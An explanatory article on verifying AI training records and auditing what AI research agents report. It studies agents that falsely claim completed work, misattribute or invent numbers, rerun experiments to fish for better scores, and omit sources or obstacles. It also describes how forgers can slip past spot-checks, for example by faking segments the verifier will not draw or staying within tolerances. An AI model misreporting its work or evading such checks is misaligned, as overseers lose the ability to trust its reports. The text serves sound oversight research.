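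2. The provider trains the model, keeps a checkpoint at regular intervals and publishes a commitment to all of them.
3. A random number that becomes known only afterward selects some of the intervals, and a committee repeats the training in each one.
4. At the end of each interval, the committee computes two gradients on the same batch, one from its own weights and one from the provider's. It rejects the run if they differ too much.

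The researchers compare gradients because the learning rate and other parts of the update can make a deviation look small in the weights. They sort the differences by size and set a separate limit at each of many percentiles, because adding all the differences into a single distance could hide a large change in a few weights.

To test detection, 200 of 1,000 intervals were altered in training runs for two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. In each altered interval, the provider left out a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, secretly used lower precision or changed the input data. The check rejected all the altered intervals and none of the honest ones. With intervals of one step, the differences were typically 700 to more than two million times the limit.

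They also tested a provider who knows the limits and stays just within them while trying to change particular predictions. Without any check, this attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight language model. With the gradient check, it changed none, even at 2,000-step intervals. A check based on the l2 distance between weights also stopped the attack at one-step intervals, but at 2,000-step intervals the attack succeeded every time.

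These detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee repeats. If the committee checks 5% of all intervals and the provider alters one, the provider has a 95% chance of escaping detection. Su and colleagues therefore require a deposit, which the provider loses if it fails an audit. The table shows their estimates for a million steps of training on a 25-million-weight part of Qwen3-4B, with a committee of five and intervals of 2,000 steps.

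| Share of intervals checked | Added computation | Committee cost | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $12.40 | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $18.60 | $181 |

The table lists 14.3% added computation, which is lower than the design would suggest. If each of the five members repeats 5% of the steps, together they repeat 25% of the training, so the true overhead may be well above the listed figure. The table also leaves out the computation needed to measure the tolerance.

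That measurement could be a problem for an agent that tries 200 different settings. When Su and colleagues reused a tolerance across fine-tuning datasets, the check wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. At a 1.1% rate, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals about 24% of the time. The design also depends on most committee members being honest.

### Making cheating unprofitable

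The deposit is meant to make cheating unprofitable, a weaker goal than catching every forgery. Zhao, Chen and colleagues set this goal in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024). They wanted to replace the otherwise useless calculations that secure cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin with the training of useful models.

Zhao and colleagues describe a trilemma: it is difficult to build a scheme with perfect security, checking that takes little computation, and controllable difficulty (a predictable amount of work per task). Nobody knows how to check a training log with little computation and still prove that no forgery can pass. A scheme could instead pay whoever reaches a certain accuracy, which is easy to check, but then nobody can predict how much work the task will take. Zhao and colleagues give up perfect security to get the other two.

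In their scheme, the prover has to use random seeds that do not exist until the task begins. It publishes a hash after each stage of training, and the verifier then repeats a few stages chosen at random. If provers do not compete for the same task, honesty pays better when

chance of being caught × (payment + fine) > computing cost saved

Suppose run 137 costs $1 to carry out and the prover receives $2 for it. A prover who fakes 10 of the 100 segments saves $0.10. If the verifier repeats one random segment, it misses the forgery 90% of the time. But the 10% chance of losing the $2 payment costs the prover an average of $0.20, twice what it saves, so the prover earns more by running every segment honestly, even if there is no fine for cheating.

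Zhao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for provers who race one another to finish a task. The number of checks required grows with the logarithm of the number of stages if there is no fine, but a fixed number is enough if the fine is comparable to the payment.

An incentive of this kind doesn't work if the prover gains something besides saved computation. Su and colleagues include this gain in their own condition, along with the risk that an audit fails an honest prover:

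(p − f) × L > S + (1 − p) × V

Here p is the chance of catching a prover that cheats, f is the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, L is everything the prover loses after a failed audit, S is the computing cost saved by cheating, and V is any other gain from cheating successfully. Suppose p is 5%, f is 0.5% and S is $1. If V is zero, L must exceed about $22. If V is $500, because a good result helps the prover win a contract worth that much, L must exceed about $10,600.

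The verifier also needs a reason to do the work. If the penalties deter all cheating, a verifier can save money by approving every log unread, and cheating becomes safe again. Zhao and colleagues call this the Verifier's Dilemma. In their solution, the prover trains some stages (20% in their experiments) with one of two alternative seeds, without revealing which stages. The different seeds do not harm the model. Verifiers earn money for each of these stages they identify, which they can do reliably only by repeating the training. A laboratory that uses one AI agent to check another could plant known deviations in the same way to test whether the second agent is really checking.

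### Who pays when an AI agent cheats?

These calculations assume the prover wants money and acts on the expected gain. An AI agent normally has no money of its own and doesn't pay for the computation it saves. If it invents run 137, its operator loses the deposit. Mentioning a fine in the agent's instructions may change its behavior, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this. A fine also can't deter honest mistakes, such as confusing two log files.

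Penalizing the operator can still work, because the operator can choose a more reliable agent, restrict its access to the logs or check its work before submitting it. This resembles an employer's liability for an employee. Penalties work less well when the operator cannot detect the agent's false reports either, or when the agent works inside a laboratory where nobody has made a deposit.

Re-execution exposes a false segment whatever the prover's motive, so a verifier who doubts that penalties will deter an agent needs a higher chance of detection instead. A single check per run may deter a company that wants to save money, but it would miss most forgeries by an agent that fakes a few segments for another reason.

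### Sampling other kinds of agent work

*Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) extends random re-execution to other computations, including data processing, language model queries and agents' plans. The prover stores hashes of its intermediate results in a Bloom filter, a compact table used to check whether a given hash was stored, with a small chance of a false match. The verifier recomputes a random share of the results and looks up their hashes in the filter.

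This catches a prover who skips work, but not one who computes every intermediate result correctly and then reports a different final answer. To catch that, the verifier also has to repeat some tasks completely and compare the answers. The verifier's work grows in proportion to the share of results it checks, so checking half takes about half as much computation as the original job.

An agent's work is harder to repeat than a training step because the agent may phrase the same plan differently or get new results from a web search. Dallachiesa and colleagues propose hashing methods that treat similar texts as equal, which again requires a tolerance for differences. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) examines workflows that combine language models with search and other tools, where the median of several repeats is used to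 settle a challenge. The fixed threshold for accepting a difference, rather than the number of repeats, limited security in those workflows.

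## 2025 to 2026: what AI research agents misreport

From 2021 to 2025, researchers forged training logs to test verification schemes. Researchers have documented simpler false reports from working AI agents, and an auditor can detect many of them from the agents' own files. An auditor who knows which kinds are common can spend money on the checks that catch them.

### Early evidence from 2025

Transluce, a research organization, reported in April 2025 that a test version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run Python code even though it had no tool to run it. Transluce studied conversations, so there were no experiment logs to compare with the claims.

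In the same year, Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated the AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes complete manuscripts. They found invented numbers and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026).

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested agents on MLR-Bench, which asks them to propose a machine learning idea, try it out and write a paper. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Because this figure combines the two kinds of failure, an auditor can't use it to decide which check to run. Re-execution exposes a result that no run produced, but a badly designed experiment that was really run will give the same result again.

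MLR-Bench relied on AI reviewers to score the papers, and a paper can read well even if nobody ran its experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on an automated reviewer alone. In that evaluation, a review that included the experiments' artifacts revealed three kinds of failure.

### 135 papers from nine agents

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents the same 15 open research problems. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied the problems. Each problem was an unpublished follow-up to a paper by the scientist who supplied it, and came with conditions that a good answer had to meet. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

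The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and written rules of conduct, including one that every number in the new paper must trace to an entry in the logs. They had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, eight H200 GPUs. The researchers restarted them up to five times to review and improve their work. Unclear rules or lack of time therefore cannot explain much of what went wrong.

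Each agent handed in a paper, its code and its logs. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, graded every submission four times against a list of criteria, and a submission met a criterion only if at least three of the four gradings said so. To pass the integrity check, it had to meet every criterion on honesty, about 18 on average. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed and 114 failed. Three problems were especially common, and many submissions had more than one:

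- In 90 submissions, the paper did not match the code.
- In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.
- In 68, the agent falsely claimed to have completed work.

Other problems were less common: 23 submissions used held-out test data during development, 21 drew misleading comparisons, and 15 misreported the results of the baseline (the existing method used for comparison). Only two submissions presented numbers written into the code as if a program had computed them.

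Some of the false claims were close to the truth. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read the judge's explanations and found a paper that claimed 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten random seeds when the agent had used nine.

In a separate completeness check, 128 submissions lacked required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, a training log for each seed, or a record of attempted work. Without these records, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent looked at all its results and then picked the best one.

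The table shows how the agents differed. Each figure is a number of submissions out of 15.

| Agent | Passed the integrity check | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
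| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Newer versions did better. Claude Opus 5 passed on none of its problems and Opus 5.5 on four, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11. These rates may soon be out of date.

The six lowest-scoring agents still had no passing submissions when Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the criteria, which allows about one failure per submission.

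Submissions that passed took a median of 2.3 hours to produce, and those that failed took 9.2 hours. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this difference disappeared after they controlled for the agent and the problem, because slower agents also tended to be weaker. An auditor should therefore not treat a long run as a warning sign.

### How an agent comes to claim unfinished work

Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 randomly chosen submissions to find out why the agents fell short. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, either taking a narrow test as proof that it had met a broad requirement or accepting a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent noticed an unmet requirement and carried on without fixing it, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

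In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run was complete. This program took its list of runs from the script instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

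The resulting claim that the work was complete was false, but the record suggests a programming mistake. Anyone who compared the number of runs with the original plan would have found the error.

Earlier systems also had trouble judging their own work. Ding and colleagues mention ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated itself.

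### How far to trust the verdicts

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the most successful of the nine agents, so it graded its own papers. To test the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' points about whether a paper had met its goal. But they did not ask the scientists about integrity, so this agreement is not direct evidence for the 114 integrity failures.

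The judge was fairly consistent with itself, and its integrity verdict varied between the four gradings for only 11 of the 135 submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It was more lenient, passing 12 submissions compared with six for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has established which judge's verdicts are closer to a human expert's.

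Both judges failed the same 17 of the 30 submissions, even though the sample was chosen to include some that had passed the first time. Both also found the fewest failures among OpenAI's agents, more among Anthropic's, and the most among the three with publicly available weights. The OpenAI agents' lead is therefore unlikely to come only from an OpenAI model's bias toward its own company's agents.

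The second judge may have had a bias of its own. The share of criteria it marked as failed was 8.6 percentage points lower than the first judge's for Anthropic's agents and 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's. With only 30 submissions, this difference could be due to chance.

The models also ran in different software. For example, a program meant to check whether a submission was complete much more often failed to run for some of the Claude agents than for others. Part of the gap between agents may come from these software differences rather than the models.

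### Tracing the numbers by hand

A failed integrity check does not show whether an agent invented a number or copied a real one from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by tracing 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could also look through other files.

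Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The table shows what the annotators found for the other 211.

| What the files contained | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The value, recorded for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| The value, but only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| No entry that supports the value | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) did appear in the agent's own files. The sample over-represented numbers that an automatic checker had already tied to a source. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated the share at 81%.

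One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's. Another presented a standard deviation as an average error, and a third reported the result from one seed as the mean of three. An agent that reported run 173's accuracy as run 137's would make the same kind of mistake.

Some of the six numbers without a source came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing but not saved them, so the six are not necessarily invented.

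Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labeled, but only after one revised four labels to fit the written rules. When that annotator relabeled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels, five labels changed, all toward "wrong source". The sample may therefore understate how many numbers were misattributed.

A more serious difficulty is that the files contain so many numbers that almost any value will appear in them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed this by testing deliberately wrong values, made by adding seven to the last digits of reported numbers, so that 0.8749 became 0.8756. About 88% of these wrong values matched an entry in the files. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would probably have matched an entry by chance, which is how many the annotators found in the files.

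The details still point to misattribution in many cases. If a paper's number matches the baseline's score on the same measure, a mix-up is more likely than coincidence. But a few numbers matched only an unrelated line. One paper reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, and the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The agent may have calculated that number without saving the calculation, or it may have made the number up. Misattribution's share of the unsupported numbers could therefore be well below 81%.

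### Why both accounts can be true

Lee and colleagues emphasize work that the agents claimed but never did. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that an agent typically did the work and then attached some of the results to the wrong experiment. Both teams used the same submissions, and much of their disagreement comes from what each counted.

Lee and colleagues counted failures by paper, and a single false statement is enough to fail a paper. The judge failed 84% of the papers but only 20% of the individual criteria (469 of 2,376). An agent can therefore report most of its work correctly and still fail on most papers.

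Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-traced only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, so their sample also leaves out most claims about work. It excludes a false "400 epochs" or "ten seeds", as well as sentences such as "we repeated every experiment". The sample therefore provides little evidence of how often agents claim work they did not do. The 68 submissions that the judge flagged for such claims are better evidence, despite the doubts about the judge.

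The 85 submissions whose numbers contradicted the evidence fit either account, because a baseline's score reported for the new method and an invented score would both contradict the logs.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also broke down the judge's verdicts by type of criterion, and found that most failures concerned the match between the paper and the work:

| What the criterion tested | Share failed |
|---|---|
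| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| Claims about which work the agent carried out are true | 26% |
| Baseline results are reported honestly | 8% |
| Results are not selectively reported | 5% |
| Results are not written into the code by hand | 1% |

These results make it more important for an auditor to trace a number to the run that produced it than to confirm that the number appears somewhere. The exact shares may not carry over to other kinds of research, because the 15 problems came from fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science, and only some involved training a model.

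### Many near-identical runs, one reported result

The 5% rate for selective reporting may be too low, because the judge worked from the files in the agent's folder. If an agent deletes its unsuccessful runs or overwrites earlier results, those results will be missing from the folder.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test called InnovationEval, in which researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, could also read the agents' transcripts. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training.

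Both agents reported better results than this. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents then submitted the best result for each dataset.

Picking the best of several repeated runs inflates the score in the same way as picking the best of 200 equally good settings. If the agent picks the best run separately for each dataset, luck raises every score in the table.

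Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them. A verifier who re-executed only the selected runs would find nothing wrong.

InnovationEval covered one research task and a handful of agents. It shows that strong models sometimes report selectively, but cannot show how often.

### Obstacles and sources left out

An agent can also mislead its readers by leaving out something that happened during the work. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two of its tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles, such as a missing file that blocked the work. Suppose the file with run 137's training data is missing and the agent uses another dataset without saying so. The reported accuracy of 91.2% may be correct, but readers will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

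In InnovationEval, the agents' write-ups sometimes omitted the source of an idea. Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. It achieved the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, but its write-up did not mention SDPO or indicate that the method built on existing work. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5 and Sol also barely acknowledged the earlier methods they had drawn on, and described their own mechanisms in detail even though these had little effect.

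In one problem from *Into the Unknown*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a disappointing result more openly. Its method for modeling the forces between atoms missed a target for data efficiency and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. Sol centered the paper on these results and reported the limitations. The paper fell short of the scientist's standard, but it included enough information for a reader to see why.

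### Did the agents intend to mislead?

Intent matters to an auditor because an agent that misreports deliberately, unlike one that makes an honest mistake, may also try to evade checks. The evidence about intent differs between the four types of misreporting: work never done, misattribution, selective reporting and omission.

The clearest signs that a model is intentionally claiming work it never did come from tasks it cannot carry out. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini for the result of a program and insisted that it follow every step exactly. They report that the model's written reasoning often reveals intentional deception on certain difficult requests of this kind. They suggest that the way OpenAI trained the model may explain the behavior, but also list other possible explanations.

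Nobody has shown the same for the 68 submissions with false claims of completed work. Lee and colleagues call submissions that failed the integrity check "not honest", but the judge tested whether statements matched the record, not the agent's intent. Fable 5's faulty completion check shows how an agent can mistakenly claim to have completed work.

Researchers have not shown that agents misattribute numbers on purpose either. One test would be to count how often the wrong number makes the agent's method look better, since accidental errors should hurt the method about as often as they help it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the errors by where the numbers came from, not by whether they favored the agent's method.

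The evidence for selective reporting is better. The InnovationEval transcripts show that both agents repeated the runs even though they recognized that doing so would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye consider this likely to be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They leave open whether the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently, so the transcripts don't establish that the agents set out to deceive the reader.

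The evidence is mixed on whether these omissions are deliberate. GPT-6 Astra searched the code it had been given for the term "SDPO", so it was aware of the method that its write-up left out. OpenAI's newer models failed to mention obstacles, but extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that many of them were not attempts at concealment.

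## 2026: cheaper checks on training records

If an agent may have faked its training log, the verifier needs evidence that the training happened. The verifier can get it by repeating random segments of the run, but this requires suitable hardware and, for a short run, repeating much of the work. Several schemes from 2026 try to save effort by using measurements that a program collects during training. SciCheck and ReplayAudit use them to assess a run or to choose which steps to repeat. Training Witnesses records every update, so the verifier doesn't have to train anything.

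### Traces of the training order

A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used the effect to test whether a checkpoint really came from the data that the log lists for it. They gave each training example a memorization score:

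score = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example

The loss measures the model's prediction error. If the average loss on held-out text is 3.20 and the loss on one training example is 3.12, that example's score is 0.08.

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the data from each of the 18 segments scored highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. A verifier can look for this pattern by calculating losses on 1% of the data, without any training. They estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original run.

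The pattern exposes checkpoints that did not come from training. In one test, a simulated forger trained the model up to the fifth checkpoint, then invented later ones by moving the weights in a straight line toward a finished model. The loss looked normal, but the invented checkpoints did not fit their listed data any better than other data. A related test estimates how much of a segment's data the prover skipped, and could distinguish a segment missing 5% of its data from a complete one.

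An agent that stopped run 137 after 2,000 steps would therefore have trouble inventing the later checkpoints. But run 137 goes through the same images about 26 times, and Choi and colleagues tested language models that mostly saw their data once. They warn that their tests may need changes for image models, and that the effect weakens near the end of training as the learning rate shrinks.

Choi and colleagues also restrict the prover's choice of starting weights and data order. The prover hashes the dataset together with a 32-bit number of its choice and uses the result as the seed for both. If a forger alters one example to push the weights in a useful direction, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and data order. Choosing the number lets developers repeat an experiment with different seeds, but it also gives an agent about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. The rule doesn't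 stop the agent from trying many and reporting the best result.

The method works poorly for undeclared data because a verifier can only calculate scores for examples it knows about. In one test, Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text from the same source to one segment. In another, they added 5% more data in the form of computer code. The memorization test showed no difference in either case. Retraining the segment did expose the extra data, and an unusually large change in the weights indicated which segment to retrain. A forger who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape both checks, so the method cannot yet detect a planted backdoor. When Su and colleagues used a memorization test as the only check, their attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions, the same share as with no check.

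*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that larger models also retain traces of their training order. The study tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of public language models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. It measured how well each version predicted the original model's training examples, and compared this with the order in which the original had trained on them. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model can match that order only by chance, so the p-value is exact. The p-value was at most about 10^−8 for all but six of the fine-tuned models.

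A verifier could use this test on an agent that downloads a model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained it from scratch, provided the original developer published the data order. The result would show where the model came from, but not whether the agent's own training steps took place.

### A blueprint and a reference run

SciCheck, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in November 2026, compares the gradients in a submitted run with those from the verifier's own run. The verifier then repeats a few random segments of the submitted run.

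Because researchers rarely know the final settings before they start experimenting, SciCheck lets the prover experiment freely and then post a blueprint for each run that needs verification. The blueprint fixes the dataset, network, settings and training procedure before that run starts. A ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict, including the rejected ones. Experiments without a blueprint leave no entry, so an agent could try 260 settings and post blueprints for only 200.

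The check has five steps:

1. The verifier trains a reference model under the blueprint, using its own share of the data, and records 15 or 16 statistics at every step. They include the loss and the size of the gradient.
2. The verifier trains a second network, the judge, to recognize unusual stretches in such records.
3. The prover trains under the same blueprint, records the same statistics and commits to its checkpoints after each epoch.
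4. The verifier applies the judge to the prover's statistics, along with two simpler tests. One looks for an epoch copied from an earlier one, and the other for a drop in the "effective signal" of the gradients.
5. The verifier draws ten segments of 50 steps at random and repeats them.

### How tampering weakens the effective signal

The effective signal, η, is the square of the average of the numbers in a gradient, divided by the average of their squares. It is high when the numbers mostly have the same sign and low when they cancel out.

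Suppose a gradient consists of the four numbers 3, 1, 2 and 2. Their average is 2 and the average of their squares is 4.5, so η is 4/4.5, or about 0.89. If an attacker reverses the sign of one of the 2s, the average falls to 1 but the squares stay the same, so η falls to 1/4.5, or about 0.22.

In general, suppose the attacker reverses each sign with probability s. A share 1 − s of the gradient then contributes to the average as before, and a share s counts against it. The expected average is (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s times the original. Because η depends on the square of the average,

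η after tampering ≈ (1 − 2s)² × η before tampering

Reversing 10% of the signs therefore leaves 64% of the effective signal, reversing 30% leaves 16%, and reversing half leaves almost nothing. Reversing every sign leaves η unchanged, though training would then increase the loss.

SciCheck rejects a run if its average η is below 40% of the verifier's. By the formula, this should catch an attacker who reverses more than about 14 to 18% of the signs, depending on the network. In the experiments, it caught every run with 30 or 50% of the signs reversed. With 10% reversed, it caught 29% of the runs of one network and no runs of the other networks.

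### Fabricated runs look normal

An agent trying to save time is more likely to skip part of the training than to reverse signs, which is a form of sabotage. To simulate skipped training, Nguyen and colleagues trained only the first part of a run and filled in the rest of the statistics by copying those from the last real epoch and adding a little noise.

They tried three statistical detectors, including the judge, and none could recognize these runs. For each detector, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated run looked more unusual than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the highest value for any detector and network was 0.56. By comparison, the judge reached 0.98 and 1.00 on two of the networks when the training data had false labels.

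A better detector might not help, because the prover supplies the statistics. An agent could run the blueprint honestly once, then submit the resulting statistics with a different model. The verifier has to repeat some of the training to check whether the reported computation took place.

### How many segments to repeat

In these fabricated runs, the forger committed the same checkpoint as the start and end of every skipped segment. When the verifier reruns such a segment, SciCheck divides the distance between the recomputed and committed end weights by the distance the recomputed weights moved from the start. These distances are equal because the committed start and end are the same, so the error is 1. The highest tolerance in the experiments was 0.84, so a fully fabricated segment failed whenever the verifier drew it.

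If a share s of a run's segments is fabricated, the run passes k random checks only if every check lands on a genuine segment. The probability of this is at most (1 − s)^k. The exact probability is slightly lower because the verifier doesn't check the same segment twice.

If 10% of a run is fabricated, 28 checks have a 5.2% chance of missing it and 29 have a 4.7% chance, so the verifier needs 29 checks for at least a 95% chance of detection. The table shows how many checks are needed for other fabricated shares, both from the formula and from an exact calculation for run 137, which has only 100 segments.

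| Share of segments fabricated | Checks for 95% detection, by the formula | Checks for run 137 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 30% | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 29 | 25 |
| 1% | 299 | 95 |

The formula depends on the fabricated share, not on the length of the run. In a run with 10,000 segments, 29 checks are 0.3% of the work, but in run 137, even 25 checks are a quarter of the work. Random checks therefore save the most computation on long runs, while agents often do many short runs.

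The formula gives a run that is 10% fabricated a 35% chance of passing ten checks. Nguyen and colleagues measured pass rates between 31% and 49%. The highest rate, 22 of 45 false runs, came from an image classifier whose runs had only 83 segments. In 21 of the 22 runs that passed, the ten draws missed the fabricated part. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which the forger had stopped training, but the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, so the error was 0.58, within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The formula doesn't account for such partly genuine segments.

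### Results and limits of SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues trained three types of network in 1,620 runs. One classified data from particle physics, one distinguished cats from dogs, and the third, an autoencoder, reconstructed handwritten digits. The team scored SciCheck with F1, which combines the share of rejected runs that were false with the share of false runs that the verifier rejected. A perfect check scores 1, and in this experiment a verifier who rejected every run would score 0.40.

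| | Physics classifier | Image classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for the full check | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| F1 for the statistics alone, with tuned settings | 0.558 | 0.433 | 0.609 |
| Honest runs rejected by the full check | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| False runs accepted, 10% fabricated | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| False runs accepted, 30% fabricated | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| False runs accepted, 50% fabricated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

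The full check rejected every run with reversed signs or false labels. The spot-check alone did as well as the full check for the physics classifier and the autoencoder, and slightly better for the image classifier, where its F1 score was 0.922.

Verification with SciCheck took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model once, mainly because the verifier has to train the reference model. For an image classifier with 300,000 weights, retraining took 7 seconds and verification took 12, of which checking the ten segments took only 0.9 seconds.

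A verifier can reuse the reference model for further runs under the same blueprint. But an agent that tests 200 different settings would post 200 blueprints, and verifying them all would take as much computation as 300 to 460 training runs. Only the spot-check is worth keeping for such an audit, though the verifier would still need to do some honest training to measure the tolerance.

SciCheck draws the segments to check after each epoch and lets the agent delete the rest, which reduces the agent's storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the agent knows that there will be ten draws, it can fake everything after the tenth. With random draws, this leaves on average about 9% of the run unprotected. The verifier can instead wait to draw until the agent has committed to the whole run, but this requires more storage. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest deciding separately for each segment, with a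 fixed probability, whether to check it, so that the agent never knows whether another check is coming.

The committed segments also need a link to the submitted model. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, SciCheck does not require the segments to form one continuous run, so a prover could commit segments from an honest run and submit a different model. Su and colleagues close this gap in their own scheme by requiring each interval to start from the committed state in which the previous one ended, and the last interval to end with the returned model. The verifier can confirm this by comparing hashes.

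These results come from models with at most 500,000 weights, and the experiments did not include the ledger. Nguyen and colleagues also did not test the spot-check against logs forged to pass it, as researchers had done with proof-of-learning. If a prover changed only one segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor, ten checks would find it in only 1.5 to 12% of cases, depending on the length of the run.

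### Letting the statistics choose the steps

Statistics that cannot settle whether a training run is honest may still help the verifier choose which steps to check. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested this on outsourced fine-tuning of language models. The company that does the training commits to its checkpoints and to the loss and update size at every step. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these numbers are, then draws part of the sample from the most unusual steps and the rest from all the others. The auditor repeats the sampled steps and bases the verdict on the results.

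For comparison, Xia and colleagues calculate that if five of 200 steps are false, checking 10 steps purely at random finds at least one false step only 23% of the time.

Ranking the steps helps only if the false ones look unusual. In 200-step runs on a model with 7 billion weights, 9 of 15 steps with the wrong learning rate fell in the unusual group, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates did. Xia and colleagues also timed audits on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using sample sizes that gave a 90% chance of including at least one altered step. Audits guided by the ranking took 49% and 67% less time than audits of randomly drawn steps in two cases with wrong learning rates, but 38% more time when the skipped updates looked normal.

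The savings may be smaller in practice, because Xia and colleagues knew which steps they had altered when they chose the sample sizes. The method also helped least with skipped updates, which occur when an agent claims training it never did. An auditor who mainly suspects missing work should therefore draw most of the sample at random.

### Recording every update

Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma introduced in September 2026, moves the repeated computation to the prover's own machine. A sealed program, the attestor, runs beside the training code and writes a signed record of each update:

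1. Before the update, the attestor records a hash of the batch, a hash of the optimizer state and a short fingerprint of the weights.
2. The training code computes the update, and the attestor records the new fingerprint and optimizer hash.
3. The attestor derives a random number from these entries and a secret. In about 1% of cases, the number tells it to repeat the update.
4. If so, it repeats the update from the original inputs. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
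5. It signs the record and adds a hash of the previous record, so that nobody can remove or replace an entry without breaking the chain.

The verifier reads the chain, checks the signatures and confirms that each update starts from the state where the previous one ended. It also calculates the final model's fingerprint and looks for it in the record, which ties the model to the run. A single processor core can do all this while the record streams in.

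The attestor also stores fingerprints of every short stretch of text in the training data. A verifier can use these to check whether the declared data contain a test question. A reworded question would have different fingerprints, so the verifier could miss it.

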